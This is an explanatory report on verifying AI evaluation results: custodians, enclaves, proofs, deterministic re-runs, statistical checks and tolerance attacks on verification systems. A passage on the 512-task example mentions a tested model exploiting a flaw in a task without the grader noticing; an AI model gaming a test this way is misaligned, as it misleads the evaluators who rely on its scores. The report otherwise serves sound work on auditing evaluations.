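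Public results rarely contain enough detail for either kind of argument. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined that repository with information about benchmarks and models, and checked which settings were reported with each result. Its minimum for repeating an ordinary test was only two settings: the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For tests of agents, it also required the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits, and no benchmark had a link to a plan registered in advance.

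In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers disclosed none of the basic settings, while the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

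These figures cover public records, mostly benchmark scores from leaderboards and similar sources. An evaluator may well have the missing settings in its files, and a confidential evaluation before a model's release may be better documented than a leaderboard entry. But an outside challenger can use only the information it has access to.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Developers and evaluators will keep the weights, many test items and hazardous transcripts secret. Publishing commitments to this material doesn't help a challenger, because the challenger has to see the material itself to find an error. In the nine-round dispute, the challenger could identify the false half only because it had seen the marks.

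Blockchain developers call this the data-availability problem. Feist (2019), in *Primer on data availability checks*, describes it in a network where some computers check every transaction while others, called light clients, download only short summaries. If a summary covers an invalid transaction, a computer that has checked the data can send the light clients a fraud proof. But if the data are never published, nobody can build that proof. The checking computers can see that something is wrong, but they cannot prove that the data are unavailable.

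A simple complaint doesn't work either. Suppose an evaluator has promised its transcripts to an approved challenger by Monday. On Wednesday the challenger complains that 40 are missing, and on Thursday the referee finds all 512. The evaluator may have uploaded the last 40 overnight, or the complaint may have been false from the start. Feist points out that network trouble can also delay data when neither side is at fault, so nobody can fairly punish either one.

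This is sometimes called the fisherman's dilemma, where the fisherman is whoever watches for faults. The referee has to treat justified and false complaints alike, because they look the same by the time it checks. If it rewards complaints, people will make false ones for the money. If complaints are free, anyone can overwhelm the referee with them. If each complaint costs something, a dishonest evaluator can keep withholding files and releasing them after each complaint until honest challengers give up. *Sharding FAQ* (2017), an early guide to splitting a blockchain into parallel parts, also says that data availability is harder to handle than disputes over computation, which interactive procedures can settle correctly even if 90% of the participants are faulty.

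Blockchains can address this problem by having each light client request random pieces of the data. If fewer than half the pieces are available, the chance that 100 random requests all succeed is about one in 10^30. Random requests could still miss a gap of a few bytes, so the publisher first applies an erasure code, which adds enough redundancy that any sufficiently large share of the pieces can rebuild the whole. For example, if the original data is two points on a straight line, any two other points on that line are enough to recover them. Once enough requests succeed, the clients can expect that some honest computer has the full data and would report an error.

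The method suits only data that anyone may download, not secret test items or dangerous transcripts. The committees described in *State of the art of Data Availability* are closer to what an evaluator needs. Their trusted members download the full data and sign a statement that it is available, and the data count as available once enough members have signed.

An evaluator could likewise deposit its evidence with a custodian before the report counts as posted. The custodian would compare every file with its fingerprint and sign a dated receipt. If a challenger later found a file missing, the receipt would show that the custodian had lost or withheld it. The challenge window would not open until the receipt was signed, so an evaluator would gain nothing by delaying. Storing 512 transcripts of 100 million tokens each would take roughly 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

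Everyone would then depend on the custodian. *A secure sequencer and data availability committee for rollups* proposes fraud proofs against the committee, with the main blockchain as the judge, and studies how far these proofs limit attackers who control some committee members. A regulator could apply the same idea by using several custodians, though each extra custodian is another place the material could leak from.

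### Letting a few challengers in

A custodian is useful only if someone is allowed to read what it holds. The original Arbitrum design is a precedent for limiting challenges to approved parties, since only a fixed list of managers could dispute a result. For an evaluation report, the list might include the developer, a government testing institute and a second evaluator, all bound by confidentiality terms.

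The developer, an institute and a second evaluator would each have drawbacks as challengers. The developer has the weights and could repeat any run, but it could also train its next model on the test items, and it has little reason to contest an error that makes its model look safe. An institute may have staff with clearance to read hazardous transcripts, but it would probably have to repeat the runs through the developer's API and trust the developer to serve the same model. A second evaluator would have the same problem, and it may be reluctant to challenge the first evaluator because it may one day want lenient treatment of its own report.

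These challengers pose the main risk of a leak because they need broad access before they know where to look. A dispute would expose at most one transcript to the referee, and the evaluator could then retire that task and keep using the other 511.

Approved challengers would also need confidentiality terms that let them go to the referee without the developer's permission, a right that outside evaluators often lack today. Otherwise, a developer that can block publication could also block a challenge. Under this arrangement, the public could learn who the challengers were, what they could read and how long they had. It would still have to trust whoever chose them, because the guarantee now requires an honest and able party on a short list, and nobody outside the list can step in.

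### Running the test in sealed hardware

Trusted hardware can run the test without showing the evidence to a challenger. Some processors can set aside an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the owner of the computer can't read or alter. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that uses an enclave to evaluate a model when the developer and the evaluator don't trust each other.

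First, the evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the dataset. An enclave starts from publicly available software, creates an encryption key, and publishes an attestation that the key belongs to it. The developer encrypts the model with that key, and the evaluator encrypts the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so neither party sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with an attestation linking it to the fingerprints of the model, code and dataset. The result and attestation go into a public log. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, users can check that the model answering them is the one that got that score.

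The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves could not use the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models, so the researchers ran a compressed version of the model on ordinary processors. The GPU used for comparison ran the uncompressed version.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
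| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. The paper gives the cost relative to a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Based on the researchers' measurements, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At those rates, one attempt at a hacking task with a budget of 100 million tokens would take about 20 months and cost $5,800 on the enclave, compared with six days and $120 on the GPU. These figures are for a model far smaller than those that outside evaluators worry about.

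Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that using GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. Such GPUs already existed, but they noted that an enclave could not yet span several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one.

Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks in which researchers broke into enclaves. They suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a forged result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, since breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the model and the test.

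The prototype's benchmarks were fixed sets of prompts. A test of an agent would be harder to run this way, because the harness and every computer the agent attacks would also have to run inside the enclave. If the agent connected to machines outside the enclave, the attestation could not cover what those machines sent back.

An attestation also doesn't reveal missing runs, since an evaluator could run the sealed test five times and publish one result. In the protocol, the enclave publishes one attestation when it starts and another when it finishes. This could provide a remedy, though the researchers don't present it as one. If both attestations had to go into a log that the evaluator didn't control, an abandoned test would leave a starting attestation in the log without a finishing one.

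### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof, of the kind that rollups are adopting, could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The party that ran the model would prove mathematically that the model with a given fingerprint gave a given answer to a given input, without revealing the weights.

Only someone with the weights can produce such a proof, and that is usually the developer. The developer would therefore see the test items, as it already can when an evaluator uses its API. The enclave avoids this problem because it hides the test from the developer as well as the model from the evaluator.

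Cost is the larger obstacle. Proving an ordinary blockchain program takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it, and Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system for proving the outputs of AI models as orders of magnitude slower too. Even if a proof cost only a hundred times as much as running the small Llama model on a GPU, the cost of the hacking attempt in the example above would rise from $120 to $12,000, and all 512 tasks would cost about $6 million.

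The parts of an evaluation that don't involve running a model take much less computation to prove than the parts that do. An evaluator could prove that 512 secret marks add up to 217, a calculation of only 511 additions. It could also prove that a simple grading program, one that compares each submission with a stored answer, gave those marks to the committed transcripts. Nobody would have to see the transcripts or the answers, and the tally would no longer be open to dispute. If the grader is an AI model, though, proving its marks means proving a model's output, which takes far more computation.

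## Re-running a neural network when two machines disagree

Running a model again and comparing the results takes much less computation than proving its output. But a challenger with the same weights and prompt can get different text even if neither side has made a mistake. The search for a wrong step only works if honest parties always get identical results, and neural networks on ordinary hardware often don't produce them, because even adding the same numbers can give different results.

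### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. After every addition, the computer rounds the result to fit. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100.4 again, which also rounds to 100. If it follows the same rules but adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

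Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in the common 32-bit format and show that the last bit of the total depends on the order of addition. Rounding both totals to 16 bits removes the difference. But with 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, the totals still differ after the same rounding, so rounding afterwards does not reliably fix the problem.

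A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. A GPU splits this work among thousands of small parallel tasks. GPU models have different numbers of processing units and different amounts of memory, so they split the work differently and add the products in a different order.

Even one GPU may add numbers in a different order from one request to the next. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software picks a method of adding to suit the batch's size. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy the server was, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software and got 80 different outputs, although the model always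 took its highest-scoring word.

### From the last digit to a different answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In the simplest setting it picks the highest, and a difference in the last digit matters only if two scores are almost equal. Suppose a model in a hacking test is about to write either "scan" or "read":

| | Score for "scan" | Score for "read" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
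| Machine A | 14.20031 | 14.20029 | scan |
| Machine B | 14.20030 | 14.20032 | read |

Each word the model chooses becomes part of its input for the next one. Once the two machines choose different words, they work from different inputs, and one may solve the task while the other fails.

Such flips are rare. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that they happen at near-ties, with no measurable drift in the model's stored record of the text before the first flip. Rechecking only the steps where the two best scores were close was enough to restore identical output. That meant rechecking 18.56% of the steps for one 8-billion-parameter model and 15.05% for a larger one. (Parameters are the individual weights, so their number measures a model's size.)

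Even a rare flip can make the referee rule against an honest party. If machines A and B belonged to an honest evaluator and an honest challenger, the search would lead to the word "scan", then to one operation inside the network, and finally to a sum whose terms the two machines had added in different orders. The referee would add the terms in its own order and rule against whoever had used a different one. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI outputs by running them again, warns that a single differing bit makes honest disagreement indistinguishable from dishonesty.

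### Verde: the same arithmetic on every machine

One fix is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this to adapt refereed delegation to neural networks. Its library, RepOps, replaces the usual operators, the large building blocks of a network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two tables. Each entry in the resulting table is a sum of products, and RepOps adds those products one at a time in a fixed order. The GPU can still compute the entries in any order or all at once, because no entry depends on another. Some of the GPU's capacity goes unused, but different GPUs produce the same bits.

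Verde then searches for the error at two levels. Arun and colleagues explain the search for training, in which a program adjusts the model's weights over many steps. Two workers train the same model and save copies of its state, called checkpoints, along the way. If their final results differ, each sends the referee the fingerprints of its checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the fingerprints differ, and the workers repeat the training between it and the previous checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often. This continues until a single training step is left. Each round has so few fingerprints that sending them all is quicker than repeatedly halving the range.

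Storing more checkpoints takes more space but reduces how much training the workers must repeat. With 20 checkpoints per round, they repeat less than 6% of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1% but store several terabytes.

The disputed step consists of many operators in an agreed order. For each operator, a worker records its type, its connections to other operators, and the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The workers have already committed to these records, because the fingerprint of each checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree built over them. The referee looks for the first operator whose records differ, and how it decides depends on what the difference is:

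| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operator or its connections | It looks them up in the agreed description of the model |
| An input | It asks which worker can connect its input to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operator's output |
| Only an output | It runs the operator |

The referee has to do some of the network's arithmetic only if the outputs differ and nothing else does. Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model, and the referee can split a large operator further if that is still too much.

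An evaluation runs a finished model instead of training one, but the same search applies. The model generates text one token at a time, so the referee can first find the disputed token and then the disputed operator.

RepOps slows the model down by an amount that depends heavily on the GPU. The table gives the extra time compared with standard software:

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
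| Llama-1B, generating output | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| Llama-1B, generating output | T4 (16 GB) | 218% |
| Llama-1B, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Llama-1B, training | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Llama-8B, generating output | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |

This overhead would apply to all 512 tasks, even if nobody challenged the report, because a challenger can't reproduce a run that used ordinary arithmetic. It is still small compared with the overhead of a cryptographic proof. Arun and colleagues estimate that refereed delegation, including the second worker, takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, while a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much.

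RepOps has two limits that rule out the largest models for now. It guarantees identical results only when the model runs on a single GPU, and it supports only 32-bit numbers, because GPUs follow the arithmetic standard less consistently in smaller formats. Large models run on many GPUs and usually use 16 bits or fewer. Arun and colleagues expect that fixing the order of operations would also work across several GPUs, but they leave that to future work.

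### Identical output on a busy server

Engineers who build model-serving software have been working on a narrower problem, which is how to give a request the same output whatever other requests share its batch. This property is called batch invariance. The definition in *CoRun* (2026) also requires the output to stay the same for any position within the batch.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes that stop the batch from affecting the output by using one cautious method for every operator. Xin and colleagues measured the time per token in these modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times normal. They noticed that the batch doesn't affect many of the faster methods either. The output normally changes because the software switches between methods as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine the choice of method, which reduces the time per token to between 1.04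 and 1.17 times normal.

Detent's tests included a model with 70 billion parameters running on four GPUs with 16-bit numbers, which RepOps cannot handle. But the guarantee covers only one exact set-up, including the type of GPU, the version of the serving software, how the model is divided among the GPUs and the values Detent has fixed, so a challenger with different GPUs could still get different bits. An evaluator who relied on this method would have to commit to all these details along with the harness, and a challenger would have to copy them.

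*BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch and leaves the arithmetic unchanged. In tests on two models, it added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model generate tokens at full speed, then checks them in batches of a fixed shape before releasing them, going back to correct any that don't match. A year ago, exact repetition looked likely to slow any large model substantially, but the slowdown now looks modest for a developer that controls its own servers.

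### Whole numbers and rounding logs

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) avoids hardware differences by using fixed-point arithmetic and software that carries out floating-point operations identically on every machine. Fixed-point arithmetic keeps a set number of digits after the point, so it in effect works with whole numbers. In a dispute, the parties first narrow their disagreement to one node of the network's graph. They then translate that node into instructions for a simple simulated computer and keep narrowing until one instruction is left for a blockchain to execute. The system can run a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on an ordinary PC without a GPU.

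Conway and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-point arithmetic may slightly reduce accuracy. An evaluation of the converted model therefore tests a slightly different model from the one customers use. Even a loss of accuracy too small to matter to customers could change which tasks the model passes, so readers would have to infer that the report's conclusion also holds for the released model.

Srivastava and colleagues keep floating-point numbers and control how they are rounded. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most differences between GPUs. Occasionally, two GPUs' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records whether it rounded up or down whenever a result is close to one. An auditor who repeats the training follows the recorded choices.

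This method gave identical results on three types of GPU. An auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones, so it has to log millions. The log for a small language model was about 20 megabytes per step. According to Srivastava and colleagues, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The largest model they tested, with 117 million parameters, was far smaller than the models that outside evaluators now test.

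### TAO: accepting small differences

The other repair is to let the results differ slightly and check whether the difference is too large to come from rounding. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in an optimistic system. The model's owner commits to the weights, the graph of operators and the largest difference allowed at each operator. An asserter runs the model and posts a commitment to the input and output, which opens the challenge window.

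A challenger runs the model on its own hardware and opens a dispute if its output differs by more than the allowance. The search then resembles TrueBit's. In each round, the asserter cuts the disputed part of the network into consecutive slices and commits to each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger recomputes the slices and names the first one whose output is too far from its own. That slice becomes the disputed part for the next round, and the process repeats until one operator remains.

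The system uses two kinds of allowance. The theoretical bound follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Each operation can introduce a relative error of at most *u*, which is 2^-24, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. If a computer adds the numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ one after another, the error in the total is at most

*ku* / (1 − *ku*) · (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|), where *k* = *n* − 1 is the number of additions.

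For 4,096 additions, that bound is about 0.024% of the combined size of the numbers. It assumes that every rounding error pushes the total in the same direction, which hardly ever happens. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the factor multiplying the combined size falls to about 4*u*√*k*, with at least 99.93% confidence. TAO uses this version, which gives a bound of about 0.0015% for the same sum, sixteen times tighter.

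Yao and colleagues set the empirical threshold by running each model on 50 inputs on four types of GPU and recording how far the results of each operator differed. They tripled the largest differences as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. The empirical thresholds guide the search, because a loose allowance could hide an error until it was too late to locate it.

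The final decision depends on the size of the remaining difference. If the asserter's output breaks the theoretical bound, a calculation is enough to rule against the asserter. If it stays within that bound but exceeds the empirical threshold, a committee runs the operator on its own machines and votes. The members need much less computing power than the challenger because they run only one operator, but most of them must be honest.

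Using a committee weakens the guarantee, because an honest challenger can lose a close case if most of the members are dishonest or incompetent. In the dispute over a simple program, one honest challenger was enough because the referee could determine the right answer. A regulator could reduce the committee's risk by choosing the members itself, for example from several government laboratories. As with Arbitrum, a trusted central body could replace the blockchain that Yao and colleagues used.

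TAO adds very little computation when nobody objects. Its settings added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. When each round split the disputed part of the network in two, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models that Yao and colleagues tested. During the dispute, the challenger did the equivalent of 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes, where a forward pass is one run through the whole network. The total stays close to one pass because each round covers a smaller part of the network. In tests on one of the models, splitting into twelve or more slices reduced the rounds to about three.

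Those figures are for a single forward pass, and a language model needs one for every token it writes. Yao and colleagues propose committing to the state after each token and searching for the earliest bad token before searching within the network. A transcript with a million generated tokens would add 20 rounds of halving to the 13 needed within the network. If each side took a day to reply in each round, the 33 rounds would take more than two months.

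A dishonest asserter might be able to change the output while staying within the tolerance. Yao and colleagues tried such attacks on three models, and none succeeded against the empirical thresholds, even when the thresholds were made three times looser. Against the tighter theoretical bound, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded and none did on the other two models. Against the worst-case version of that bound, the success rate reached 58.6% on one model. The system also raised no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs. These results are encouraging for the empirical thresholds, but the largest model tested was Qwen3-8B. The thresholds also depend on the hardware, so a challenger using a type of GPU that nobody has measured yet could start a dispute over an innocent difference.

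### Words at a near-tie

Allowing a small tolerance for numerical differences doesn't stop two machines from choosing different words, such as "scan" and "read", when the words' scores differ only in the fifth decimal place. Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties fix a tie-break rule in advance. If several tokens score within a set margin of the top one, the model takes the first in alphabetical order, or the one that a committed random number selects. With a margin of 0.01 and alphabetical order, both machines in the example would write "read".

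The alphabetical rule prevents disagreements over near-exact ties, but machines can still disagree when the gap between two words is close to the 0.01 margin. Suppose "read" is behind "scan" by almost exactly 0.01. Machine A computes a gap of 0.00999, treats the two as tied and writes "read". Machine B computes 0.01001 and writes "scan". Gaps this close to the margin are probably about as common as near-exact ties, so honestly run machines would still occasionally write different words.

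It helps if the challenger feeds the asserter's transcript to the model, instead of generating its own text, and checks how each word scores given the words before it. The challenger accepts any word whose score is within the tolerance and moves on to the next, so an early near-tie no longer affects everything that follows. This is also faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the words of a finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

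Accepting either word lets the evaluator choose among transcripts, though. If a transcript passes through ten near-ties with two acceptable words at each, there are 1,024 acceptable transcripts. An evaluator who wanted a low score could try many of them and publish one in which the model fails. Srivastava and colleagues think a similar weakness in their rounding logs is minor, since every model a trainer could reach this way still results from the agreed training. An evaluator has more to gain, because each task produces only a pass or a fail, and one different command may change the result. Exact repetition removes this choice, which is a good reason to prefer it where the hardware allows.

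### Catching the wrong model

Many faults that matter to an evaluation affect every transcript. For example, the provider may be serving a compressed version of the model, or its software may have a bug. Karvonen and colleagues describe two recent cases. When some companies served the Kimi K2 model, its tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. A bug in Anthropic's service went undetected for weeks and sometimes made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. An evaluator who tested either model while it was affected could have reported a low score in good faith.

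Their method, Token-DiFR, looks for such faults statistically. The provider and the checker use the same seed, so their random choices match and only small numerical differences remain. The checker runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token scores below the one the trusted copy would have chosen. In honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched the trusted copy's choices. When the provider used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the checker could detect it almost without error from 300 tokens.

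Subtle faults are harder to find if the two sides use different hardware. For one model, the basic form of Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a small increase in temperature when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the hardware and software matched. One honest set-up differed from the reference about as much as a set-up with a compressed working memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues leave users to decide whether a difference of that size is acceptable.

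If the provider won't share its seed, the checker can still measure how probable the text is under the trusted copy of the model. For some faults, this takes five to ten times as many tokens as a check that uses the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat this method by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right.

Such a test gives a probability for a whole batch of text and doesn't identify which step is wrong. It would help a challenger decide whether to open a dispute, or a referee decide whether all 512 transcripts came from the named model. It would be weak evidence of whether a single command in one transcript had been altered.

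Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check the values computed inside the network instead. The server commits to every intermediate value of a run. The checker picks a random output value, asks for the values that fed into it, and recalculates it using the committed weights. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check until it has followed a path back to the prompt. A different model would have produced different intermediate values, so some check on the path should fail.

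Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes, but the checker sees a few of the model's weights. The method is good at catching a provider that has swapped in a cheaper model. It is much less likely to catch one that runs the right language model and then tampers with part of the output, which Anchuri and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also describe a version for two servers that disagree, which finds the honest one using a search like those above.

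### What Gensyn's Judge certifies

Judge, a product in which one AI model assesses the output of others, already applies a dispute procedure to AI evaluation. Its maker, Gensyn, wants untrusted machines to share AI work and employs most of the researchers behind Verde. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes the product's first use, a prediction market on reasoning problems. Models bet on the answer to a problem as evidence gradually appears, and early correct bets pay more. The judging model then looks at all the evidence and decides which answer wins.

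Judge runs on software that gives identical results on different devices, and uses Verde to settle disputes. If two providers run the same judging model on the same evidence and report different decisions, the referee can find the operator where their runs diverged. Gensyn contrasts this with judges that depend on closed models such as GPT-5, which the developer can update without notice and nobody else can reproduce.

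Judge certifies that the declared model gave this decision on this input, not that the decision is right. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* compares the guarantee to a signature on a cheque, which confirms who signed but not that the bank will pay. It also says that Verde doesn't detect a model's hallucinations.

In the example of the 512 tasks, Judge could settle a dispute over whether the grading model marked task 171 as a pass, which would catch an evaluator who altered the mark. But if the model being tested had exploited a flaw in the task and the grading model had failed to notice, every honest party who ran the grader again would get the same wrong pass, and the referee would confirm it.

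### Models behind an interface

All these methods require someone other than the asserter to have the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of open models, but many of the models that matter most to regulators are closed, and outside evaluators can usually access them only through the developer's API.

Such an evaluator can't defend the model's arithmetic in a dispute, because Verde and TAO require the party defending a result to produce fingerprints of what happened inside the network, and the evaluator has only the text. The developer would have to defend that part of the report. It would need to sign each response, which it would also have to do to vouch for the model's version, and be able to repeat the run on request. The evaluator would then answer challenges to the harness and the marks, and the developer would answer challenges to the model's output.

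The developer would also have to keep the exact model version, serving software and GPU type available until the challenge window closed. This is a burden because developers update their systems often, though a short window would limit it.

Nobody can contradict the developer unless someone else can repeat the run. Srivastava and colleagues accept that, for closed models, their method works only if the trainer trusts the auditors with the weights. Yao and colleagues suggest that authorised checkers could operate under regulation or contract. A government institute might run the model on the developer's premises, so that the weights never left the building. If a dispute reached its final step, the referee or committee would need the inputs of one operator, which can include a table of weights. This table would be a small part of a large model, but the developer would probably insist on confidentiality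 terms.

An outsider with ordinary API access can do much less. They can send the same prompts again, but the responses come from whatever version the developer is serving that day, on hardware the outsider can't see, in a batch with other users' requests. With enough samples, a statistical comparison could show that the model behind the API now behaves differently from the one that produced the transcripts, but not whether the developer served the wrong version during the evaluation or has updated the model since.

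## Random outputs and agents: when an honest re-run gives a different score

A second run of an evaluation will usually give a different score, even with the right model version and identical hardware, because models normally generate text partly at random. An agent's score also depends on the computers and websites it uses, which may have changed since the first run. So a challenger who gets a different score has not necessarily found an error.

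### Replaying a run and running it again

In a replay, the checker repeats a recorded run by giving the model the same prompt, the same seed and the tool responses stored in the transcript, then compares the model's output with the recorded output. If the two differ even though the hardware and software match, the record contains an error. Verde's search for a faulty operator uses replays.

A fresh run starts the task again with a new seed, so if the transcript for task 171 records a failure and a fresh run succeeds, both results can be genuine. Many fresh runs can show that a reported score is unlikely, but not which entry is false.

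An evaluator might hope to avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its highest-scoring word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported software bug and automated tests check the fix. They ran three open models in two harnesses, at two temperatures, ten times each. These are some of the results:

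| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% |

Across the twelve set-ups, the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove it, because small numerical differences can still change a word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then wrote that it would "search" for some code in one run and "check" it in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched a whole folder and solved the task.

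The lower temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points, so an evaluator who used it to get steadier scores would have measured a weaker agent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

Multiple-choice tests are an exception. The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, without generating any text. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, recommend this method where it is available because it involves no random choices. It doesn't work for tasks that require the model to reason in writing or use tools.

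### How far apart two honest scores can be

In the invented report, the model passed 217 of 512 tasks, or 42.4%. Suppose each task is an independent draw with a 42.4% chance of success. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and its long-run average, is then

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.424 × 0.576 / 512) = 2.2 percentage points.

Both runs vary, so the typical difference between them is √2 times the typical variation in a single run, or 3.1 points. Two honest scores will be within about 6 points (1.96 × 3.1), or 31 tasks, of each other in 95% of cases. A challenger who got 45% or even 48% would not have shown that the report was wrong.

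This calculation overstates the tolerance, because both runs use the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model answering the same question differently from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Only the first matters when someone repeats a fixed set of tasks. If task *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, the standard error of one run is

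√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)) / *n*.

Tasks the model always passes or always fails add nothing to this sum. Suppose the model always passes 160 of the tasks, always fails 238, and passes each of the remaining 114 half the time. Its average is still 217 passes, but the standard error falls to √(114 × 0.25) / 512, or 1.04 points. Two honest runs should then differ by at most about 3 points, or 15 tasks, in 95% of cases.

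Measured variation also tends to be smaller than the simple formula predicts. For a score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.1 points for the strongest of their three models in one harness, and a median of 1.5 points across all set-ups. The median would allow two runs to differ by about 4 points. None of the three models is close to today's strongest, so an evaluator should measure the variation for the model and tasks in question.

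Measuring each task's success rate takes many attempts, but a referee with only two lists of pass/fail results can instead use the sign test, which counts the tasks on which the lists disagree. If both runs are honest, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, so the difference in passes should stay within about 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. Suppose a challenger's run passes 235 tasks, including 39 that the evaluator's run failed, and fails 21 that the evaluator's run passed. With 60 disagreements, the limit is about 15 passes. The difference is 18, so the referee has some reason to doubt the report.

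One honest evaluator in twenty would fail a test with a 95% limit, whereas in Arbitrum an honest asserter never loses its bond. A referee could raise the limit to 99.9%, but it would then ignore differences of up to 25 passes, or about 5 points, and many false reports would be accepted.

Bisection doesn't help with fresh runs either. In the example with 114 uncertain tasks, two honest runs would disagree on about 57, and the search would lead to one of those disagreements.

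### Reporting the most convenient of five runs

An evaluator who wants a low score can run the whole test five times and report only the lowest result. On average, that result is 1.16 standard errors below the true average. This lowers the reported score by about 1.2 points, or six tasks, with the 1.04-point standard error, and by about 2.5 points, or thirteen tasks, with the simpler estimate of 2.2 points. A drop of this size would rarely make a capable model look incapable, but it could move a score below a threshold in a developer's safety policy.

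A re-run would seldom expose an evaluator who reports the lowest of five runs. The 95% limit for the difference between two runs is 2.77 standard errors, more than twice the evaluator's average gain. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the difference between the reported score and a single re-run would exceed that limit about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest evaluator. The challenger could learn the model's true average almost exactly by running the test hundreds of times, but the reported score would still carry the noise of a single run. The 95% limit would then be 1.96 standard errors from the average, and the lowest of five runs would fall below that range about 12% of the time (1 − 0.975⁵).

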